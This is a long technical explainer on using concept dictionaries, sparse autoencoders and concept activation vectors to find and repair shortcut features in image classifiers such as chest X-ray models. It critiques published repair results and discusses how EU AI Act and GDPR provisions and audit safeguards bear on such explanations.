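0.2 × (1 − h) / (0.2 × (1 − h) + 0.8)

If the hit rate is 75 percent, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of an unsuspected fault from 20 percent to about 6 percent. At a hit rate of 37 percent, which Méndez and colleagues found for faces without a short list, the chance falls only to about 14 percent. For a cue the search cannot detect, such as invisible scanner grain, the chance stays at 20 percent.

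The engineer can estimate the hit rate of her search by adapting Adebayo et al.'s experiment. A colleague trains several copies of the classifier with different planted faults, uses the spurious score to confirm that the copies rely on them, and mixes in some sound copies. The engineer then searches every copy as she would the real classifier, without knowing which are faulty. She can calculate her hit rate from the faulty copies and her false-alarm rate from the sound ones. The planted faults should include weak and rare ones, since a search that finds only severe faults may miss those that arise naturally.

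Suppose she plants tags that each appear in 1 percent of the X-rays, and her search finds nine out of ten of them. If she then searches the real classifier and finds nothing, that is fairly good evidence that it doesn't rely on a visible tag that is at least as common. It is little evidence about a tag in one X-ray out of 3,000, and none about a blur or a compression trace unless she planted those too. She can report which kinds of fault she searched for and how often her search finds them, but not that the classifier has no shortcuts.

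## Whether acting on a concept repairs the model

Suppose the engineer finds an atom for the hospital tag and confirms, by editing X-rays, that the classifier relies on the tag. She now wants the classifier to ignore the tag and still recognise pneumonia, but changing the model along the atom's direction may not achieve this.

### Three kinds of repair

The example of the dog on the lawn shows how her options differ. As before, its activation is (2.2, 1.6), the atoms are grass = (1, 0) and fur = (0.6, 0.8), and the dog class has weights (0.5, 1). The dog score is 2.7, of which 0.5 comes from the photograph's one unit of grass. Suppose that 0.5 is the fault.

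Suppression changes the activation while the classifier runs:

a′ = a − λh

Here h is the concept's direction and λ is the amount to remove. Removing one unit of grass gives (1.2, 1.6) and a dog score of 2.2. This edit needs no training, but it also removes grass as evidence for classes where it is relevant, such as "lawn mower".

The engineer can instead change the weights by retraining the network to minimise its usual classification error plus a penalty, which is a multiple of the squared slope of the class score along h. For the dog class, the slope along grass is 0.5. Weights of (0, 1.375) would reduce that slope to zero and still add 1.1 to the dog score for each unit of fur. She can also apply the penalty to the dog class alone.

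She can also change the training data by collecting photos of dogs on bare floors, removing or relabelling misleading images, or showing the network rare combinations more often. For this, the dictionary only has to help her find the right photos.

### From a strange cluster to a corrected network

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, followed a repair from start to finish on photographs of skin lesions, images from inside the gut, chest X-rays and heart recordings. Some artefacts were already in the data, such as rulers next to skin lesions. Others they planted: a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view in 20 percent of melanoma images, a timestamp in 10 percent of the images of diseased guts, and extra brightness in 10 percent of the X-rays showing an enlarged heart. The procedure has six steps:

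1. Calculate how much each neuron in a layer contributes to each prediction, and group images for which the contributions are similar. Alternatively, group neurons that the network uses in similar ways. People then inspect the unusual groups and decide which reflect an artefact.
2. Train a CAV to separate the images that contain the artefact from the others.
3. Score the remaining images by the dot product of their activations with the CAV. Inspect those with the highest scores, correct their labels, retrain the CAV and repeat.
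4. If the artefact has a location, use a heatmap of this score to find its pixels.
5. Correct the network by suppression or with a penalty.
6. Test the network on clean images and on images with the artefact inserted into every class.

The choice of method affects which artefacts the first step finds. For the skin classifier, grouping ordinary heatmaps isolated the black circle, which always appears in the same place, but did not bring the images with rulers together. Grouping the contributions of internal neurons found both. An artefact can also be too common to stand out. Pahde and colleagues added noise to half of the heart recordings from one class, and those recordings formed a cluster that looked normal. In the third step, the CAV scores revealed rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed.

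The best CAV for detecting an artefact differs from the best one for removing it, for the reason given earlier about reading and encoding directions. For removal, Pahde and colleagues recommend a "Pattern-CAV". With yes-or-no labels, this is the average activation of images with the artefact minus the average activation of images without it.

The table shows accuracy on clean images for a ResNet50 after four corrections of the planted artefacts.

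| Correction | Skin (circle) | Gut (timestamp) | Chest (brightness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the artefact's pixels | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not applicable |
| Penalty along the CAV | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Suppression in every image | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Suppression only under a set condition | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Pahde and colleagues conclude that every method kept accuracy on clean images high. This seems too favourable to suppression in every image, which scored 14 points lower on the gut images and 9 points lower on the X-rays than conditional suppression, which is applied only when, for example, the CAV detects the artefact in the image. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced the conditional approach and found that it reduced the harm to useful features while keeping reliance on the spurious ones low. However, an artefact the detector misses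 goes uncorrected.

All the corrections improved accuracy on images with the artefact inserted, but they didn't always remove the fault. After conditional suppression, the skin classifier's accuracy was 0.87 on clean images and 0.60 on images with the black circle. The circle may cause part of that gap by hiding some of the picture. The gut and chest classifiers did better, with accuracies of 0.92 and 0.76 on images with the artefact.

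Pahde and colleagues also report how far the TCAV score for the artefact lies from 0.5, which they take to mean the network does not rely on it. The penalty along the CAV brought this distance to 0.00, 0.07 and 0.00 on the three datasets. But the penalty trains the network to have no slope along the CAV, and TCAV measures the sign of that slope, so these results mostly show that the training worked. Inserting artefacts into images is a better test because it changes the pixels.

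Pahde and colleagues built each direction from labelled examples of one artefact rather than taking it from an extracted dictionary, partly because extraction doesn't guarantee that any atom will represent the artefact. They leave repairs with SAEs to future work. Their results probably show what suppression can do under fairly good conditions.

### When a useful feature shares the direction

They call the loss of useful features "collateral damage". It can happen even when the engineer has labelled every image correctly. Suppose photographs with a lawn contain on average 1 unit of grass and 1.5 units of fur, because dogs are often on lawns, and photographs without a lawn contain no grass and 0.5 units of fur. The Pattern-CAV for "lawn" is the difference between the two averages:

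(1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8)

Removing one unit of this direction lowers the dog score by 1.6 instead of 0.5, and the extra 1.1 comes from removing information about fur. The stronger the spurious correlation, the more of the useful feature ends up in the direction. The engineer could reduce the problem by comparing dogs on lawns with dogs elsewhere, so that both groups contain similar amounts of fur, but she would need enough images of dogs off lawns. Pahde and colleagues give the real example of a network that may represent the colours that indicate a skin lesion together with natural variation in skin tone.

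They also warn that removing a bad strategy doesn't teach the network a good one. If the X-ray classifier relied on the tag so heavily that it never learned to recognise diseased lungs, suppressing the tag leaves it with little basis for a diagnosis.

### Tracing concepts through a vision transformer

An SAE usually describes one layer, but Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, wanted to trace how concepts in early layers lead to concepts in later ones, and to use these connections for repairs. They adapted the cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE developed for language models. Each layer of a transformer contains a small network called an MLP. The transcoder turns the input to each MLP into sparse codes, then rebuilds the MLP's output from the codes of that layer and all earlier ones. Each atom therefore has one direction that detects it and a separate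 output direction for each layer it helps rebuild.

The result is a "concept circuit", a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges show how strongly one atom promotes another. The weight of the edge from atom s to a later atom t is

ŵ(s→t) = P(s and t are both active) × ⟨Σ d(s, l), e(t)⟩

The sum adds up the directions d(s, l) that s writes to the layers l between the two atoms, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product with e(t), the direction that detects t. Suppose "fur texture" writes (0.5, 0) to one layer and (0.3, 0.4) to the next, and (1, 0.5) detects "dog". The written directions add up to (0.8, 0.4), and the dot product is 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1. If both atoms are active in 2 percent of cases, the edge weight is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. Multiplying by the probability gives a low weight to atoms that almost never occur together but have a large dot product by chance.

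To check whether the edges matter, Chen and colleagues took 50 random ImageNet classes, set the ten upstream concepts with the highest edge weights to their average values, and measured the network's accuracy. They repeated this with random concepts and with concepts ranked by only one of the two factors in the formula.

| Model | Unchanged | Top ten by edge weight | Random concepts | Top ten by dot product only | Top ten by co-activation only |
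|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Supervised transformer | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Removing the top ten concepts lowered CLIP's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.22. Removing random concepts did not lower CLIP's accuracy and slightly lowered that of the other two models. Combining both factors picked out more influential concepts than using either alone. The random comparison may be too easy a test, as in the aircraft study, if most random concepts have little to do with the class. An influential concept is also not necessarily a fault, since removing legitimate evidence lowers accuracy too.

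To find faults, Chen and colleagues looked for concepts that have a high edge weight to a class but rarely occur with it. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, this picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Earlier researchers had already reported both shortcuts, so this was not a blind test. The rule could also miss the hospital tag. If most of the pneumonia X-rays have the tag, it would have a high edge weight and often occur with the class, so the method would classify it as a "causal" concept. To reduce this risk, Chen and colleagues counted co-occurrences in images from three collections, but an engineer with X-rays from a single hospital can't do that.

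### The 11-point gain on Waterbirds

Chen and colleagues tested repair with a linear classifier on CLIP's last layer, using Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background usually indicates the right answer. They traced one circuit for training images with water backgrounds and another for those with land backgrounds, using gradients to estimate which concepts drove each prediction. They assumed that concepts in both circuits describe birds and that concepts in only one describe the background, then replaced the background concepts with their average values.

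| Repair | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Standard SAE | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Random active concepts | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Concept circuits | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 11.0 percent on Waterbirds. This is a gain of 11 percentage points on one group, waterbirds with land backgrounds, where the circuit method has an accuracy of 0.71 and SpLiCE has 0.60. SpLiCE is an earlier concept-based repair in which a person selects land-related concepts to remove from the last layer. Compared with no repair, the circuit method's gain is 23 points.

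The main results leave out both groups with water backgrounds. A repair could therefore raise the last column just by making the classifier answer "waterbird" more often, and the results wouldn't show the added errors on landbirds on water, the other group with a misleading background. The random removals seem to have shifted the classifier toward "landbird" instead, since it then got every landbird on land right but only 22 percent of the waterbirds.

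A simple control would be to leave the concepts unchanged and lower the score needed to answer "waterbird" until accuracy on landbirds on land also falls to 0.95. If accuracy on waterbirds on land then rose to about 0.71, the circuits would have added nothing. The rule for choosing concepts might also remove real features of waterbirds as background. Most waterbirds in the training images are in front of water, so a feature such as webbed feet might appear only in the water circuit.

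### Why average accuracy misleads

The repaired classifier got slightly worse at classifying landbirds on land, the more common case, and much better at classifying waterbirds on land. A team that looked only at average accuracy might reject such a repair. Suppose a hospital's X-rays carry a tag that points to the right diagnosis in 95 percent of images and the wrong one in the other 5 percent.

| | Common X-rays (95%) | Rare X-rays (5%) | Average |
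|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 98% | 60% | 96.1% |
| After the repair | 95% | 80% | 94.25% |

The repair halves the classifier's error rate on the rare X-rays, but average accuracy falls because the classifier gets worse on the common ones, and there are 19 times as many of those. Among 10,000 X-rays, the repaired classifier makes 100 fewer errors on the rare ones and 285 more on the common ones.

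Average accuracy still matters, because those 285 patients matter too, but it depends on the mix of images, which may change. In a hospital where the tag is misleading half the time, the repair would raise average accuracy from 79 to 87.5 percent. It improves the average wherever the tag is misleading in more than about 13 percent of X-rays. The team has to decide which mix it expects and how serious each kind of error is, and it needs the accuracy for each group to do so.

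### Steering an atom doesn't always move it

Anyone who repairs a model along an atom's direction assumes that the atom will respond as intended. Gu, Beattie and colleagues tested this in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026). They raised or lowered an atom's code, used a decoder to turn the altered activations back into an image, and checked how the atom responded. Atoms that describe single patches responded with the intended sign only 64.4 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance.

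Steering worked better for atoms that describe the whole image, with 87.0 percent of responses going in the intended direction. To move one of these atoms, Gu and colleagues changed many patch atoms at once, choosing those that influenced it most. When they changed more than 32 patch atoms, this method moved the target more, relative to other whole-image atoms, than steering along the plain gradient did.

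Gu and colleagues attribute the failures to limitations of both the SAEs and the decoder. A repair inside a classifier doesn't need a decoder, so the 64.4 percent success rate may understate how often it would work. Still, the result is a good reason to measure the effect of changing an atom before relying on it. Steering single images can also succeed without repairing the model. Vanian and colleagues corrected wrong deepfake predictions by changing concept codes, but they had to know which predictions were wrong.

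### When there is no fault to repair

A benchmark for repairs is useful only if the model has learned the shortcut. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, planned to use Waterbirds to test whether SAEs separate a spurious feature from the useful ones. They defined the score as

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (ideal accuracy − original accuracy)

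The ideal accuracy comes from a classifier trained on data without the correlation, and a score of 1 means that the removal did as well as clean data would have. But DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer didn't seem to pick up the shortcut, so their original accuracy was already close to the ideal. When the gap is that small, minor changes in accuracy cause large swings in the score. If the original accuracy is 95 percent and the ideal is 96, a change of one point in either direction moves the score to 1 or −1. Dhimoila and colleagues found the score too noisy and dropped the test.

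The classifier that Chen and colleagues built on CLIP clearly had a problem with waterbirds on land, so a benchmark can suit one model and not another. Engineers should therefore confirm that their own classifier has the fault before repairing it, for instance with the spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues used.

### Repairs that don't need a dictionary

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several repairs that use no concept dictionary. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. The researchers linked the condition to the patient's sex in 95 percent of the training images. They then tested the networks on the original test images, on images without the link, and on images with the link reversed.

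The simplest repair is rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations more often during training. Other methods split the network's internal representation into a part for the disease and a part for the patient's sex, and penalise any statistical dependence between the two, measured by distance correlation in one method and mutual information in another. An adversarial method instead trains the network so that a second classifier can't recover the patient's sex from its representation.

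The table shows AUROC, the percentage chance that the network scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. An AUROC of 50 is no better than guessing. The last column is for a second task, detecting deposits in eye scans, where the shortcut is an artificial image filter.

| Repair | Chest, original | Chest, link reversed | Eye, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 46 | 74 |
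| Rebalancing | 88 | 84 | 90 |
| Adversarial training | 83 | 64 | 93 |
| Distance correlation | 79 | 49 | 88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 88 | 85 | 98 |
| Mutual information | 88 | 85 | 97 |

Rebalancing alone raised the score on the reversed chest images from 46 to 84. The more complex methods added at most one point there, but helped more on the eye scans. Distance correlation combined with rebalancing was the most consistent method across the three datasets (chest images, eye scans and handwritten digits). Rebalancing also raised the score on the original chest images by nine points, so a repair doesn't always lower performance on ordinary data.

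After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still recover the patient's sex with 67 percent accuracy from the part of the representation used for the disease. Its accuracy was 85 percent before the repair and 54 percent after rebalancing combined with distance correlation. As an earlier section showed, a network can contain information without relying on it much, so finding the tag's atom still active after a repair doesn't mean the repair failed.

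These methods require a label for the shortcut on each training image, and the engineer has to be able to retrain the network. Rebalancing also needs some images that break the pattern, such as X-rays with a tag but no pneumonia, so that it can show them to the network more often. The benefit may be small when the shortcut is weak. On the handwritten digits, Müller and Berens saw no substantial gain until the link held in more than 85 percent of cases.

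Müller and Berens didn't test any dictionary-based repairs, and Pahde and colleagues' comparison of corrections doesn't include rebalancing, so it isn't clear which approach works better on the same fault. But the two can be combined. An engineer can use a dictionary to identify the tag as a possible problem, use a CAV to help label the X-rays that have it, and then rebalance the data. Concepts may be more useful for finding and labelling a fault than for removing it. Large vision-language models may also be able to do some of this work. *LVLM Aided Alignment of Task Specific Vision Models* (2026) reports that using them reduced reliance on spurious features without requiring fine-grained feedback.

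### Cleaning skin-lesion data

In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) used concepts to clean a training set. They trained a vision-language model without class labels to describe each image in a way that distinguishes it from others. On 29,967 photographs of skin lesions, the model produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture". These referred to coloured calibration patches, which appear next to benign lesions and can lead a classifier to call any lesion with a patch benign.

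Xiang and colleagues picked the ten groups of phrases that best predicted which images came from the collection with patches. They used these groups to flag 6,463 training images, removed those images and retrained a linear classifier. They then pasted patches into images of malignant lesions that the classifier had previously got right. With the patches added, the classifier got 74.9 percent of these images wrong before the cleaning and 59.9 percent wrong after it.

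This is a real improvement, but the patch still misleads the classifier in six cases out of ten. The filter found 83.4 percent of the images with patches, and 95.5 percent of the images it flagged had one. If these rates hold for the training set, about 1,200 images with patches remained, which may have been enough for the classifier to keep using the shortcut.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the concepts contributed. Xiang and colleagues used labels for the patch collection to choose the groups of phrases, and could have used the same labels to remove that whole collection. Most of the images removed in the cleaning showed benign lesions, so the new classifier may call lesions malignant more often whether or not they have a patch. That alone would reduce the errors in this test. Xiang and colleagues don't report accuracy on clean images, including benign ones, which would show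 whether this happened.

### Adjusting a self-driving planner

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a driving planner in general rather than repair a known fault. The planner uses one front camera and the car's recent motion to propose 50 paths, then scores each one and picks the best. They trained an SAE on the planner's internal activations and added a small adapter network that uses the SAE's codes to predict and correct errors in the scores. They kept the rest of the planner fixed.

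The adapter reduced the average distance between the chosen path and the one the car actually took by 3.44 percent. A similar adapter that used the raw activations reduced it by about 2.75 percent, or 80 percent as much. Another control, with an encoder trained for the task from random weights, reduced it by 2.86 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding an adapter, and the SAE contributed perhaps 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points.

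Steering was again only moderately reliable. Gagvani and colleagues edited images to turn traffic lights red or to add stop signs or pedestrians, and noted which atoms responded. They then raised the codes of these atoms directly. In 61 percent of cases, the planner's braking changed in the direction expected from the edits, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.17. They tested the planner only on recorded drives. A real car's next camera image depends on what the car has just done, so small errors in its path can build up, and these tests can't measure that.

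### A minimum test for a repair

Once the engineer has confirmed that her classifier relies on the tag, she should test the repaired version in four ways:

1. Test it on held-out images where the shortcut doesn't help. These should include X-rays without tags and X-rays with tags in every class. None of them should have played a part in finding the atom or in choosing the layer and the strength of the correction.
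2. Report accuracy separately for each combination of diagnosis and tag, and give the lowest figure together with the number of images behind it. If a rare group has only 100 test images, an accuracy of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.
3. Check abilities that the repair should leave alone, such as the diagnosis of other diseases.
4. Compare it with a repair that uses no concepts but has access to the same images and labels. Rebalancing is a good choice if she can retrain the network. If she can't, she can at least try a different decision threshold.

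A useful score for the third check comes from Dhimoila and colleagues, who multiply the share of the unwanted ability that a change removes by the share of the other abilities it preserves. Removing 90 percent and preserving 90 percent gives 0.81, while 50 percent of each gives 0.25. The score is zero if the change does nothing or destroys every ability.

If the comparison repair does just as well, the engineer doesn't need the atom to fix the classifier, though she may have needed it to notice the tag. Suppression would still be useful when she can't retrain, for example because the hospital bought the classifier without its training data. In that case she should try the conditional version first, since it hurt performance on clean images much less in Pahde and colleagues' tests.

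## Whether a dictionary can serve as evidence to regulators, courts and auditors

The engineer in the earlier sections has a reason to be careful, because she ends up with a broken model if she fools herself. A company that sells the same classifier to hospitals may gain from showing outsiders a dictionary that makes the model look good, and it usually controls the model, the images and how the concepts are extracted.

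### What EU law requires

None of the main EU provisions on explaining AI systems requires a concept dictionary. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates. A chest X-ray classifier would normally fall in the second group, as a medical device. The Act calls the company that develops the classifier the "provider" and the hospital that uses it the "deployer".

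The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to explain its output. A provider may therefore include a dictionary but doesn't have to. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide from aai-institute, likewise treats explainability techniques as contributing to compliance. Any dictionary included must presumably be correct too, so the instructions would contain an error if an atom named "cloudy lung" responded to a hospital tag.

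The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that the people who supervise a system while it runs can interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available", so a dictionary is again optional. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This could count against a dictionary, because in Furby and colleagues' study, people who saw a model's concepts agreed with it more but did not become significantly more accurate.

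The provider also has to compile technical documentation for the authorities. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists what this must include, such as the system's general logic, the main design choices and the measures that help deployers interpret the output. It names no explanation method, so a dictionary could be included as supporting material. An outsider may learn more from the test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons", which are also on the list. The wording leaves open whether extracting a dictionary counts as a test. If it does, a company that ran ten extractions would have to file ten reports, including any with unfavorable results.

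Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, the deployer owes a person affected by a decision a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A dictionary can't explain the system's role, which depends on who saw the output and how much weight they gave it. It might help explain the main elements if the output largely determined the decision. BEUC, writing on behalf of consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. Someone who learns only that "fur" contributed 2.2 to a score would struggle to challenge the decision.

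Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so a patient would not have this right over an X-ray classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The article also applies only where no other EU law grants the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, published a commentary arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect alongside the older right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

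The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. The company doesn't have to disclose the algorithm itself. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the dispute began when a customer failed an automated credit check and couldn't get a mobile phone contract.

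A list of directions in a network's activations is mostly irrelevant here, because it doesn't tell a layperson how the company used their data. But if a company chooses to explain its model with concepts, the words "actually applied" still matter. They suggest that a plausible explanation isn't enough and that it must also be faithful to the model, although the Court was dealing with credit scores, not image classifiers. If a doctor makes the diagnosis and only consults the classifier, the right may not apply at all.

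| Provision | Who must explain what | Concept dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider tells the deployer how to interpret the output | Permitted |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider makes it possible for staff to supervise the system | Permitted |
| AI Act, Annex IV | The provider documents design and testing for the authorities | Permitted |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer explains a decision to the person affected | Permitted, but covers only part of the explanation |
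| GDPR | The company explains how it used a person's data | Mostly beside the point |

### When the duties begin

The duties on providers don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 target. The Commission calls their standards voluntary but "decisive for legal certainty", because they help companies understand what to do and authorities know what to check.

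The postponement covers only the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14 and the duty to keep technical documentation. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the uses in Annex III as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet.

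The X-ray classifier may be exempt from the duties for longer. If the company sells the first unit before August 2028, later units of the same model stay exempt until the design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If retraining the classifier to ignore the tag counts as a significant change, the company has a reason not to fix the fault. The European Parliament and Council have also told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law protects people well enough to limit some of the Act's duties, which may include those in Articles 13 and 14.

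Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci interviewed eight European experts in law, compliance and AI between December 2024 and March 2025 for *From Regulation to Interaction* (2025). The experts said that the Act lacks concrete guidance on what an adequate explanation is, that common explanation tools are too technical for most users, and that few companies have the skills to use them well. Several feared that companies would adopt superficial explanations just to satisfy the rules.

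The sample was small. Only eight of the 50 people the researchers contacted took part, and seven of them worked in the private sector, where vague rules cost money. Their fear still seems reasonable. A gallery of neatly named atoms is easy to produce and looks like an explanation, and an official with no standard to check it against has little basis for rejecting it. Some of the experts wanted regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test ways of complying under supervision. The amended Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox by August 2027.

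### How the analyst's choices change the account

Extracting a dictionary requires several decisions that the law doesn't specify, and each can determine whether the hospital tag appears in the company's report.

| Choice | How it can hide the tag |
|---|---|
| Layer | By the last layer, the network may have merged the tag with other evidence for pneumonia |
| Method | ACE discards rare segments, so a rare tag may get no atom |
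| Number of atoms | A large dictionary may divide the tag among several atoms |
| Seed | Some runs may return no atom for the tag |
| Probe set | The company may use no X-rays from the hospital that adds the tag |
| Atoms shown | The tag may rank eleventh in a report that shows ten |

The number of atoms in a dictionary affects the ranking. Suppose the tag adds 0.6 to the pneumonia score and two signs of disease add 0.3 each. In a small dictionary with one atom for the tag, the tag ranks first. A larger dictionary might split the tag among six atoms that add 0.1 each, much as Choi and colleagues' larger CLIP dictionary had six atoms related to golden retrievers. Both signs of disease would then rank above all six, although the classifier relies on the tag as much as before.

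Three layers, four methods, three dictionary sizes, ten seeds and two probe sets give 720 possible dictionaries, before anyone decides which atoms to show or what to call them. As an earlier section showed, two of these dictionaries can reconstruct an activation equally well but lead to different explanations of the same decision.

Even a stable finding can disappear if someone chooses which dictionary to report after running several extractions. If a text tag in the corner of an image ranks among the five most important concepts in 90 percent of extractions, the chance that at least one of 20 independent extractions leaves it out of the top five is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. The company can then show only that extraction without saying anything false in its report. This can also happen without any intent to deceive. An analyst who keeps the extraction with the clearest pictures would tend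 to lose the tag if they find pictures of lungs clearer than pictures of corner text.

When a person supplies the concept, as in TCAV, they must also choose comparison images. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out that a concept activation vector (CAV) can depend strongly on these images, whose selection is rather arbitrary. They also prove that two ways of computing a CAV, Pattern-CAV and the newer FastCAV, give the same direction up to a scaling factor. If a company reports that both methods agree on the same images, that is no evidence that the result would hold with different comparison images. Concept explanations can also be deliberately manipulated.

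### Safeguards for an audit

The company can file a plan with the auditor before it extracts the dictionary. The plan should specify the layer, the method, the number of atoms, the measure of importance and the rule for selecting which atoms to show. It should also state which result would count against the company, for example "an atom for text or labels ranks among the ten most important concepts for any diagnosis". Otherwise the company can explain away an unfavorable atom after finding it.

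The company can still run extractions in private and then file a plan with the settings that gave the most favorable results. The auditor can make this harder by choosing the seeds and probe images after receiving the plan. In the example above, one run with a new seed would miss the tag 10 percent of the time, and three independent runs would all miss it 0.1 percent of the time, no matter how many runs the company had tried beforehand. New seeds don't help if the chosen layer or method misses the tag in every run, so the auditor should also try at least one other layer and one other method.

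Better still, the auditor would do the extraction, which requires access to the model itself. With only a file of activations, the auditor could build a dictionary but couldn't edit an X-ray to see whether the diagnosis changes, or confirm that the activations came from the version hospitals use. Annex VII of the Act lets the outside body that assesses a high-risk product ask for access to the trained model, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. An auditor whom the company picks and pays also has an interest in the result, though a weaker one than the company's.

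Companies may object that such access exposes trade secrets. The 2025 GDPR ruling offers a possible compromise. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that believes the required information includes a trade secret must tell an authority or court, which then balances the interests. An auditor could similarly have full access under a duty of confidentiality and publish a report of the findings.

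If the company does the extraction itself, it should release the whole dictionary to the auditor rather than a selection. This is practical, since a dictionary of 32,000 atoms with 768 numbers each takes up only about 100 megabytes. The release should include the codes, the images behind each atom's name, the part of the score that no atom explains, and every run the company discarded. X-rays are medical data, so the images can't be made public, but an auditor can inspect them securely. Even with full release, nobody will read all 32,000 atoms, so a company could still hide a tag among them. The auditor therefore needs to be able to sort the atoms by importance for each class and search for ones that respond to small, bright or unusual regions.

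Replication by a second team, using its own X-rays and choice of method, is the hardest safeguard for a company to get around. The teams can find different atoms as long as they reach the same conclusion about whether the classifier relies on the tag.

If two experts have each extracted a dictionary and disagree, a court can test their predictions rather than decide whose atoms look more convincing. In the example of the dog on the lawn, the two dictionaries predicted different drops in the dog score if a bare floor replaced the lawn. The court can ask both experts to write down such predictions and have a third person edit the photographs. The experts should agree on the edited images before anyone runs the classifier to see who was right.

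### Explaining a model afterwards or building a readable one

Some researchers would avoid most of these problems by refusing to use models that need a separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019, arguing that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can interpret directly. Part of her objection, as Oh (2024) summarises it in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, is that an explanation produced after training ("post hoc") only approximates what the model does and doesn't directly show how the model does it. An explanation that always matched the model would have to reproduce its whole computation, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere, and an outsider usually can't tell where. Oh also cites proofs that finding explanations that are both simple and faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models.

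The concept bottleneck is a common attempt at a readable image model. One part of the network scores a photograph of a bird on named concepts, such as "curved beak", and a second part predicts the species from those scores alone. This seems to put a regulator in a much better position, because the company fixes the concepts before training and can't pick the best of 720 dictionaries afterwards, and because the model is built so that its prediction depends on the displayed scores.

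*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* raises a serious difficulty for this view. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined the standard benchmark for these models, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with annotated concepts. They trained ordinary classifiers on only the human annotations, and the best of these identified the right species 37.5 percent of the time. The reported accuracy of widely used bottleneck models is above 70 percent. The bottleneck models must be getting information from somewhere other than the annotated concepts.

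Researchers usually give every training photograph of a species the same concept labels, even when grass hides a bird's legs. These labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82 percent of the time. Because each species has its own fixed list of labels, a network that recognises the species in some other way can get all the labels right without detecting any of the concepts.

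To find out where the information enters, Saralajew and colleagues forced a network to compute each concept score from a small patch of the photograph. A separate classifier's accuracy at identifying species from the concept scores fell from 72 to 43 percent, close to what the annotations support. Even then, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often relied on the bird's head. In concept embedding models, which also pass hidden vectors to the second part of the network, the concept scores barely changed when the researchers covered the relevant part of the bird. The displayed scores were also not enough to reconstruct these models' predictions.

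Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that the 37.5 percent isn't an upper limit. Only one person annotated each photograph, and a network may legitimately detect finer differences than "present" or "absent". The experiments with patches and covered parts are better evidence than the gap in accuracy, though they too concern only birds.

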